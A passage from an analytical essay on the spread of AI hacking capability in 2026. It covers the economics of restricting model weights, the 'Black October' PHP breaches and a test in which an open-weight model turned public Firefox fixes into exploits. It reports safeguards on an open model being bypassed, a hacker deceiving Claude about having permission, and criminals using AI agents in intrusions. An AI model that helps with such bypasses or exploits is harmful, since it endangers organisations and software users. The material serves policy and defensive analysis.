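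A more serious problem, at least for hacking, is that the model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. In 2026, groups often got a substitute because a company like Moonshot published one, which made it available to everyone on the same day. This changes the calculation most for opportunistic attackers. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after six months, they have a substitute for the second half of the year whatever the first developer does. The restriction has kept the capability from them for six months, which is a real but temporary benefit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models criminals can run privately matter more to them than Mythos does.

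Hardware still slows some people down after a model is published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which rules out most small hospitals and most lone hackers unless they rent the model from a company that hosts it.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

A defender-first window, such as the one Glasswing partners had, protects people only if the partners finish deploying their defences before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey derives the chance of this. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of $\mu$ a year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of $\lambda$. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval $dt$ at time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$, and the chance that attackers still have nothing at that time is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of length $\tau$ gives

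$$P = \int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Take a deployment rate of 2 a year, so that defenders need six months on average, and a window of six months. With $\lambda$ at 0.95,

$$P = \frac{2}{2.95}\left(1 - e^{-1.475}\right) \approx 0.52.$$

In 25% of cases attackers get a substitute first, and in the remaining 23% the window closes before either side has finished.

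| Defenders' rate per year | Length of window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two weeks | 7% |
| 2 | Six months | 52% |
| 2 | One year | 64% |
| 4 | Six months | 74% |
| 0.4 | Six months | 15% |

Doubling deployment speed helps more than doubling the window's length. Defenders who work at a rate of 2 beat these attackers only 68% of the time, however long the window is, because the attackers keep looking for a substitute throughout.

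The rate of 0.4 in the last row is a rough estimate from Anthropic's open-source scan. Between 22 May and 2 November, the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460, while maintainers patched 532 more. If the backlog grew steadily, they were patching about 0.4 flaws a year for each flaw in it. This is probably too low for genuine flaws, since some of the unchecked reports were wrong and Anthropic misses some patches. Companies repairing their own code are clearly faster. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation. The true rate for open-source software would have to be five times this estimate to match the 2 a year in the worked example.

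### Nonproliferation or resilience

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue for lasting restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they want governments to control it much as they control materials for weapons of mass destruction, by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards. They don't expect defenders to catch up in every field. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and much of the software that runs power and water systems goes unpatched for years because operators can't shut it down or its maker has gone out of business. The Glasswing backlog supports their point about patching.

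*Superintelligence Strategy* does less to show that a restriction can last when any fixed level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Chip controls can slow the training of a foreign company's next model, but they can't undo the release of one it has already published. China does have its own reasons to keep AI that could be used as a weapon from terrorists, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer, but Chinese companies kept publishing stronger hacking models throughout 2026. Their proposal looks more practical for biology, where a terrorist also needs materials and laboratory skill that governments can control separately.

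The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for resilience instead in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think nonproliferation is very hard to enforce and makes society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everybody. The June order illustrated this fragility, since one letter took a model away from all its users in an evening. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see who sent it and to how many people. The hacker who told Claude he had permission exploited the same lack of context.

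Resilience takes time to build, though, and someone has to delay the threat in the meantime. A hospital that will have better defences next year is better off if criminals get a new hacking model in December rather than June. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply most strongly to permanent controls that need surveillance to enforce, and much less to a developer withholding its own model for six months, which requires no new powers. Some fields also have no equivalent of the email provider. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA comes close, but one missed order would be enough for the screening to fail.

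Uren goes further. In June he called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and he wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Events have mostly supported his view, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests in December, although it needs far more than a desktop to run. But delaying the spread of such models can still help, even if governments can't prevent it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before most attackers had a model that could find them, and those flaws are no use to anyone who gets such a model now.

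Toner's case for an adaptation buffer, time to prepare before a capability spreads, rests on the same reasoning. But the people who most need the buffer may not be able to use it. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands will need access to the most advanced tools. A regional hospital outside the programme benefits only if its suppliers are in the programme and the hospital installs their patches. Toner did also ask for large defensive projects to begin at once. By Commey's formula, she would be right to put the effort there, because paying more people to check reports and write patches would do more for open-source software than adding a few months to the next restriction.

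## Did the predicted harm follow once the capability was freely available?

By the end of October 2026, two months after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, reported hacks had increased and emergency responders were stretched, but there was no public evidence that anyone had used the model to cause a disaster. So far, the strongest warnings from April look overstated. But two months is a short time to judge by, and some of the warnings were too vague to be proved wrong.

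### The April warnings

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), who thinks many people exaggerated the danger, collected several of these warnings. On 7 April, Anthropic predicted that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". Three days later Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in practically all the world's software, and that the result "would be chaos".

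Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread came true within five months if GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, and within seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. AISI had also said in April that more such models were likely. Anthropic's prediction about the consequences is harder to judge, because "could be severe" is compatible with any outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz said "would", so their prediction could be proved wrong, but they were imagining attackers with Mythos in April, when most of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

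### Were the model's abilities overstated?

The warnings might have failed because Mythos Preview was weaker than Anthropic had said. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks of models' ability to build attacks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. If the trend had continued, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November anyway.

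Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record among 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic. In curl, whose code several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four mistaken reports. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work and that Mythos Preview mostly made fewer mistakes and judged severity better. Maintainers later downgraded many of Claude's severity ratings, so they might disagree about severity.

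This mattered for policy as well as for Anthropic's reputation. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that Anthropic's case for restricting the model depended on its being significantly better than what attackers already had. Epoch concluded, roughly, that it was better at one of the two skills. Epoch also predicted that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That forecast is much milder than "disaster", and it fits what happened in October better than any of the April warnings do.

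Wiblin also reconsidered. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that they had been at 50% and withdrew one line from April that called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He pointed out that only the best state hackers have broken into iPhones remotely, and that a model that finds a serious flaw in a system may still be unable to combine enough flaws to get in. He stood by the general alarm because Firefox had gone from 25 security fixes in January to 423 in April, and how much of that increase was due to one model makes no difference to an ordinary user. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi similarly said that Mythos was roughly what one should expect from a larger model at that date, but that hacking ability had now become "quite scary".

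### Black October

GLM-5.3 was the first plausible test of the warnings, because anyone could run it and its safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Little seemed to happen for more than a month. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, as of 6 October, nobody had yet publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

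Then, on 21 and 22 October, so many serious flaws and break-ins came to light that people started calling the month "Black October". The worst flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that security teams at the companies Calif and Wiz had each found the same two flaws and were keeping them secret until a patch was ready. Word got out early, and the PHP developers released the patch a day ahead of schedule, on 21 October, but attackers were already using the flaws. Site owners shut down servers rather than wait, which disrupted British government services and Japanese banks. The BBC ran a live blog, which Palmer (2026), in *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift*, found rather strange for a story about code.

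Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated news digest, lists more security incidents from the same two days. GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, disclosed a maximum-severity flaw that had been in its software since 2014. Someone inserted a password stealer into a release of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to language models. The hosting company Zeabur announced it was closing after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts.

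Some of the PHP attacks had identifiable victims. Attackers accessed scrambled passwords and two-factor authentication secrets at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government. These intrusions are serious, but states were carrying out similar ones against each other long before language models existed.

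### How much of it was due to AI?

AI clearly helped to uncover the PHP flaws, but the people using it were defenders with closed models. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Wiz used a version of Google's Gemini 4. A human audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation didn't fix it, partly because nobody could work out how to attack it. In 2026 the models found a way to attack it, which agrees with Epoch's finding that the big advance was in building attacks. Silcock also reports that some sceptics thought the danger was overblown, because AI-written attacks often rest on assumptions that don't hold on a real server.

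Attackers were using AI too. The Hacker News reports signs of AI agents in the European intrusion. Le Fil IA relays Microsoft's account of a China-aligned group that used an openly available AI hacking tool against Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The group reportedly made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes extortionists who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with AI agents doing much of the work and a human approving the steps. These reports don't establish how many of the victims would have escaped if the attackers had worked without AI.

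The best-documented case, the careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, dates from before any open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that he was using someone else's account. In February 2026 a software developer's server was compromised, and the attacker copied the whole machine, including a working installation of Claude. He also had other stolen installations. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that most of the few refusals he met came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a list of strategies and estimates of the data's value, but the logs contain no sign that he earned anything.

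So closed models a generation behind the frontier had already made a novice fairly dangerous, and open-weight models were not the cause. Breaking in was also the easy part for him. Someone who wants to extort a company still has to negotiate, get paid and avoid arrest, and a better hacking model helps less with those.

Other evidence from the summer also points mostly to closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes logs, accidentally exposed by hackers, that show people of all skill levels getting help mainly from closed models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

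This record is biased toward misuse of cloud-based models, which is easier to observe. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the source of the exposed logs, notes that cloud-based models leave records of users' requests on their machines. Zhipu cannot see what a criminal running GLM-5.3 on private hardware does with it. This privacy led Saxe to predict in June that attackers would automate their work on a large scale within the year. If he is right, investigators are least likely to detect the most capable users of GLM-5.3.

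### Six releases of Firefox

Researchers can avoid this problem by trying the attack themselves. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, notes that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid alerting anyone. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could identify the security fixes anyway and attack users who were still waiting for the update.

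The model built a working attack against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it had simple tools, the public information available on the day of release and up to 48 hours. It picked out the relevant fixes without help and built a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who visited. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker would also have to pay some of those costs, but only once.

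Epoch spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach against Google's Chrome, and it failed. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked stronger at this kind of work, became available to download a few days later.

To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model needed an undisclosed flaw as well as the published fixes. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. Both browsers now update every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one weekly release, an attacker who needs two days still has about five days left before the next. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them.

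In April, *How scary is Claude Mythos?* had presented a similar feat, web pages that could tamper with the core of a visitor's fully updated computer, as one reason people were panicking. By October an open-weight model could do something similar but less drastic for the price of a laptop. This is strong evidence that the capability had spread, but not evidence of harm. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

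### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

On 6 October, when things were still quiet, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold without much changing. He added that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but as an acceleration rather than a step change. He wrote that the people warning about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

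The PHP flaws came two weeks later. The notes to a 25 October podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), list "Were we wrong" among its questions. In his 30 October essay, Lambert answered that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and that he isn't a security expert. He now thinks he should have said what "fine" meant. He expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He says someone who already expected a turbulent period might call that fine, but the word understates it for anyone else. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken of a new era of instability rather than a catastrophe.

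Some critics had told Lambert that nobody serious ever predicted a true disaster. The April quotations he collected are fairly good evidence against this, at least in Wiblin's case. Others disagreed about the events themselves, suggesting that October might be only the start. The podcast's notes link to a comment by the security analyst John Hultquist that the PHP flaws hadn't caused a disaster *yet*, and to an essay by the technology writer Azeem Azhar titled "The internet's Wuhan moment".

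Wiblin had already conceded part of Lambert's point in the spring, when he wrote that broad access to Mythos with very strict safeguards would probably have been fine. But he thought the safeguards might be the main reason it would have been fine, and an attacker can remove any safeguards from published weights.

The larger difficulty is that GLM-5.3 was released under different conditions from those in which Mythos would have leaked. By late August, defenders had had almost five months' warning, and Project Glasswing's partners had spent that time fixing flaws. Defenders also had better closed models than the one attackers could download, whereas in April there was nothing better than Mythos Preview. In Lambert's favour, a leak would also have given every hospital and volunteer maintainer the model on the same day as the criminals. But what happened in the autumn is weak evidence of how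 defenders would have fared against attackers after a leak. It is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that the world could cope with GLM-5.3 in August after a summer of preparation.

Even that assumes GLM-5.3 is a fair substitute for Mythos Preview. Blanco's figures suggest it is, since GLM-5.3 produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But Barry found that on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched only closed models older than Mythos Preview. If the index is the better guide, the real test of whether harm would follow began only in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

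### How much a quiet month proves

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that freely available Mythos-level hacking will lead to a disaster, after $T$ months on average, or that it never will. If the chance of a disaster is the same in every month, the probability of seeing none in the first $t$ months is $e^{-t/T}$ on the first view and 1 on the second. After a quiet period of $t$ months, the probability of the first view falls from one half to

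$$\frac{e^{-t/T}}{1 + e^{-t/T}}.$$

When Lambert wrote on 6 October, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about 1.3 months without a disaster. That was meaningful evidence against imminent catastrophe, because the probability drops to 21% for someone who expected a disaster within about a month ($T = 1$). It drops only to 47% for someone who expected one to take about a year ($T = 12$), and would fall to 27% only after a full year without one.

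The true figure is probably even less responsive in the early months, because attackers have to set up the model, learn to use it and choose victims before they do any damage. Victims may then take months to notice. In the spring, Wiblin listed other explanations for the lack of visible disasters: safeguards might be working, most breaches might still be hidden, or criminals might be slow to change their habits. The first explanation mostly doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, but the other two could still apply.

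The calculation also depends on everyone recognising a disaster. Lambert mentions a report from 29 October that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He reasonably discounts it because the industry has always had large thefts. But if a loss of billions doesn't count, it isn't clear what sum would, or whether investigators would have to establish that AI was responsible. Someone who said "disaster" in April and someone who said "fine" in October could both conclude from the same month that they were right.

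### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Anthropic did make some checkable claims in April, though about the model's ability rather than the consequences. It published cryptographic fingerprints of flaws it was keeping secret. When it releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that Anthropic had those findings at the time. Wiblin took this as a sign of confidence, since a bluffing company would be found out.

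A forecaster predicting consequences has to name an event that outsiders can recognise. The 2025 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted an AI-enabled incident severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. It is easy to check whether such a meeting happened, but the test measures diplomats' alarm and could miss serious harm. A hundred hospitals could lose their records one at a time without prompting an emergency meeting.

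Adding a deadline and a probability $p$ makes it possible to score the forecaster as well, which can't be done with claims like "could be severe" or "more or less fine". A common method is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Someone who gave a defined disaster an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Someone who gave it 10% would score 0.81 or 0.01. Over many forecasts, the scores would show how accurate habitual alarmists and habitual sceptics had been.

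In the week before Black October, Harvard's Belfer Center published the most deliberate attempt at this so far. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI has already happened, and work backwards to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have allowed it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

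These predictions describe how an attack would happen, so they are useful before anyone knows whether one will. A government that finds them plausible can start correcting the mistakes now, and if an attack comes, investigators can check the nine predictions against what they find. But a year without an attack can't refute a prediction about how the first one will occur. Testing whether attacks are likely would require separate forecasts with dates and probabilities.

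## When is it rational to wait for evidence before acting?

It makes sense to wait for evidence if it could change the decision and will probably arrive in time to do so. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about developing wild land. It applies fairly well to AI capabilities, because publishing a model's weights, like flooding a valley, can't be undone.

### Option value

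Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change their choice. Its value is how much better they can expect to do by seeing the result before choosing. For example, if a government would restrict a model whatever a test found, the test has no value for that decision.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) added time to this analysis, as did the French economist Claude Henry in separate work the same year. Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir, but nobody knows how much people will value the valley in future. If the government leaves it alone this year, it can still build the dam next year, but if it builds now, it can't undo the decision. A simple cost-benefit analysis averages the valley's possible values and approves the dam if its benefits exceed that average. This undervalues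 leaving the valley alone, because a government that waits can learn more and then build only if the valley turns out to matter little. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument holds even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning can favour delaying a precaution. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* applies it to firms that can't recover money once they spend it, for instance on a factory, and so have good reason to wait until they know more about prices and costs. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too, and laws are often hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer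 made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

So irreversibility favours early precaution if the harm would be harder to undo than the precaution, and delay if the reverse is true. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting can still be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour acting early.

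With AI, whether it is rational to wait for evidence depends largely on the precaution. Withholding a model's weights is easy to reverse, but a licensing system with its own agency and staff would be much harder to remove. Someone could favour withholding a model now and still, without contradiction, want more evidence before creating the agency.

As a rule, people should keep their options open when they expect to learn more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption today for consumption later.

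### A worked example

Suppose a few companies have a new hacking capability, and a government is deciding whether to restrict it. The restriction would cost $10 billion. There is a 20% chance that the capability is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of harm unless the government restricts it first. Never acting would cost $20 billion on average, so a government with no prospect of learning more should restrict it now.

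With an instant and infallible test, the government would impose the restriction only in the 20% of cases where the capability is dangerous. Its expected loss would be 2, so the test would be worth 8.

Real tests take time. Let $q$ be the probability that the capability spreads irreversibly before the result arrives, after which the restriction is useless. The expected cost of waiting is then

$$0.2\,[100q + 10(1-q)] = 2 + 18q,$$

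which is less than 10 only if $q$ is below about 44%.

It helps to separate learning from delay. A government that waited and learned nothing would still pay for the restriction if the capability hadn't spread, so its expected cost would be $20q + 10(1-q)$, or $10 + 10q$. Delay alone therefore costs $10q$, while learning saves $8(1-q)$. Waiting pays only if

$$8(1-q) > 10q.$$

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures only the benefit of learning, which is $8(1-q)$ here. Investment economists use a net option value, which is $8(1-q) - 10q = 8 - 18q$. Someone who argues for waiting by describing only what we might learn leaves out the $10q$.

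Tests also miss things. Suppose the test detects a real danger 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. An all-clear lowers the chance of danger to 7%, so the government reasonably does nothing, and it suffers the harm whenever the test was wrong. The expected cost of waiting rises to

$$0.2\,[100q + (1-q)(0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 100)] = 7.4 + 12.6q,$$

and the threshold for $q$ falls to about 21%. In general, if the test detects a danger with probability $d$, waiting is better only if

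$$d(1-q) > \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

Waiting for a test makes sense only if the government has more than about a 56% chance of finding out in time when the danger is real. A test that catches fewer dangers than that isn't worth waiting for even if the capability can't spread at all, because the risk remaining after an all-clear would still be high enough for the government to impose the restriction.

The value of $q$ depends on how long the government waits. If the capability is equally likely to spread in every month and takes $T$ months on average, the chance that it spreads within $t$ months is

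$$q = 1 - e^{-t/T}.$$

With an average of six months, $q$ over a year is 86%, and waiting a year has an expected loss of 17.6, nearly as much as never acting. With an average of 24 months, $q$ is 39% and the expected loss is 9.1, slightly less than acting now. That advantage disappears if the test misses 30% of dangers. With a perfect test, the longest worthwhile wait is about $0.59T$, which is three and a half months when the average is six months and fourteen months when it is 24.

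A constant rate is probably a poor description of open-weight release, though. In 2026 open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to catch up at hacking, so the chance of spread by that route was low for the first three months and close to certain within a year. A constant rate with an average delay of six months would put $q$ at 39% after three months. Unless someone steals the weights, a short wait is therefore safer than the formula implies, while a year's wait is riskier.

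### Which assumptions drive the result

The table changes one assumption of the original example at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if $q$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| The test detects only 70% of dangers | 21% |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 11% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 4% |
| The government recovers half the cost of the restriction if there is no danger | 22% |
| Acting after the spread still prevents half the harm | 80% |
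| The restriction prevents only half the harm, even before the spread | 100% |

The size of the harm matters most here, and it is also what people know least about. The chance of danger matters nearly as much. If that chance is 10% or lower, waiting for a perfect test is always at least as good as acting now, however fast the capability spreads. Below 10%, never acting is also better than acting now, so the chance to learn more isn't the main reason to wait. I suspect many people who say they want to wait for evidence think the danger is unlikely and would do nothing even if no evidence were coming.

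Acting early is more attractive when some of the losses it causes can be recovered later, which is the argument for temporary restrictions. Good defences make waiting safer. For example, a hospital that can patch its software quickly loses less when a dangerous capability becomes public.

The last row is the hardest case for containment, because a developer that restricts its own model doesn't stop others from releasing theirs. Zhang recounts that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other companies' open-weight models were already about as good. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have prevented little of whatever harm that level of skill makes possible. When a precaution prevents only half the harm, acting now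 has an expected loss of 20 (10 from the precaution and 10 from the remaining harm), which is no better than never acting.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University observed that people can't foresee a technology's effects early on, when it is easiest to change. By the time they understand those effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

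In the terms of the example, $d$ and $q$ both rise with time, and the question is which rises faster. Suppose that evidence of a real danger arrives at a constant rate $\kappa$, that the capability spreads at a constant rate $\lambda$, and that the government acts as soon as it has the evidence. The chance that the evidence comes first is $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$. It has to exceed 5/9, so

$$\kappa > 1.25\lambda.$$

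If the capability takes six months to spread on average, waiting is rational only if the evidence takes less than 4.8 months to arrive on average. A government that needs another three months to pass an order has to add them to the time it takes to get the evidence.

Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies easy to change, so that mistakes would matter less. In a related proposal, Winter and Bullock suggest that governments hold off on heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and giving agencies flexible legal powers. Such institutions take years to build, and they warn that a government that starts building them only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

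This seems right about institutions, and in the example it would raise $\kappa$ but not lower $\lambda$. A government with excellent testers and no way to delay a release would learn sooner that a capability was dangerous, but a foreign company might still publish it.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have built more detailed models of how quickly society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. They disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from.

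In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. If $\mu$ is the probability that there will be a disaster and $\lambda$ is now the rate at which it would arrive,

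$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

In their illustration, the probability $\mu$ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. One quiet year lowers $\mu$ only to 19.2%, and 20 quiet years lower it to 8.4%. The best policy is therefore to begin with the sectors where damage would be smallest and expand as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

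A better technology should be adopted more slowly, partly because faster improvement also makes a future disaster worse. In addition, when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a better technology should instead be adopted faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing early use, or barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The 40 or 60 years should not be taken literally, since they depend on guesses such as the 20% starting risk, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology.

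Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that last assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If nobody adopts it, nobody learns anything. Let $b$ be the benefit per period, $d$ now the damage if AI is harmful (greater than $b$), $\mu$ the probability that it is harmful and $\delta$ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period is worth

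$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b.$$

The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI if it proves safe, since society stops using it if it proves harmful. With $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$ (my numbers), someone who considered only the first period would refuse to adopt AI whenever $\mu$ was above 25%. If they also counted the value of learning whether AI is safe, they should adopt it at any $\mu$ up to 39%, even though they would expect a loss in the first period when $\mu$ is above 25%.

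Gans then compares learning from use with "lab learning", which doesn't require adoption, and asks how each changes first-period adoption relative to a world where nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI based on current evidence.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
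| From the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman because he starts from different assumptions. He thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but may miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

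Releasing an AI model as a closed service is largely reversible, although someone may distil the model before its developer withdraws it. Open-weight release is irreversible. Gans's argument therefore supports trying a model as a closed service before publishing its weights, and gives much less support to publishing them to see what happens.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company learns about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects take time to show. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too keen to expand because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns.

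The cap works because a company that is too keen to expand, but still stays below the cap, has probably seen bad news or wants to be able to stop if bad news comes. Society benefits from its caution either way, so the regulator doesn't need to know the reason. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be, and it would be hard to apply to open-weight release, which makes a model available to everybody at once.

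They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a lot. The point about learning from use is fair, but the lack of harm is a weaker reason, because a precaution can be sensible and still turn out to have been unnecessary. In the worked example, acting now is unnecessary 80% of the time but is still the right choice whenever $q$ is above 44%.

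### When waiting produces evidence

Waiting produces little evidence about a capability unless somebody investigates it in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this point about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits can see how good the technology becomes, but it learns nothing about using AI in its own business. If it pays for a pilot project, it can find out how AI works there and still decide against adopting it.

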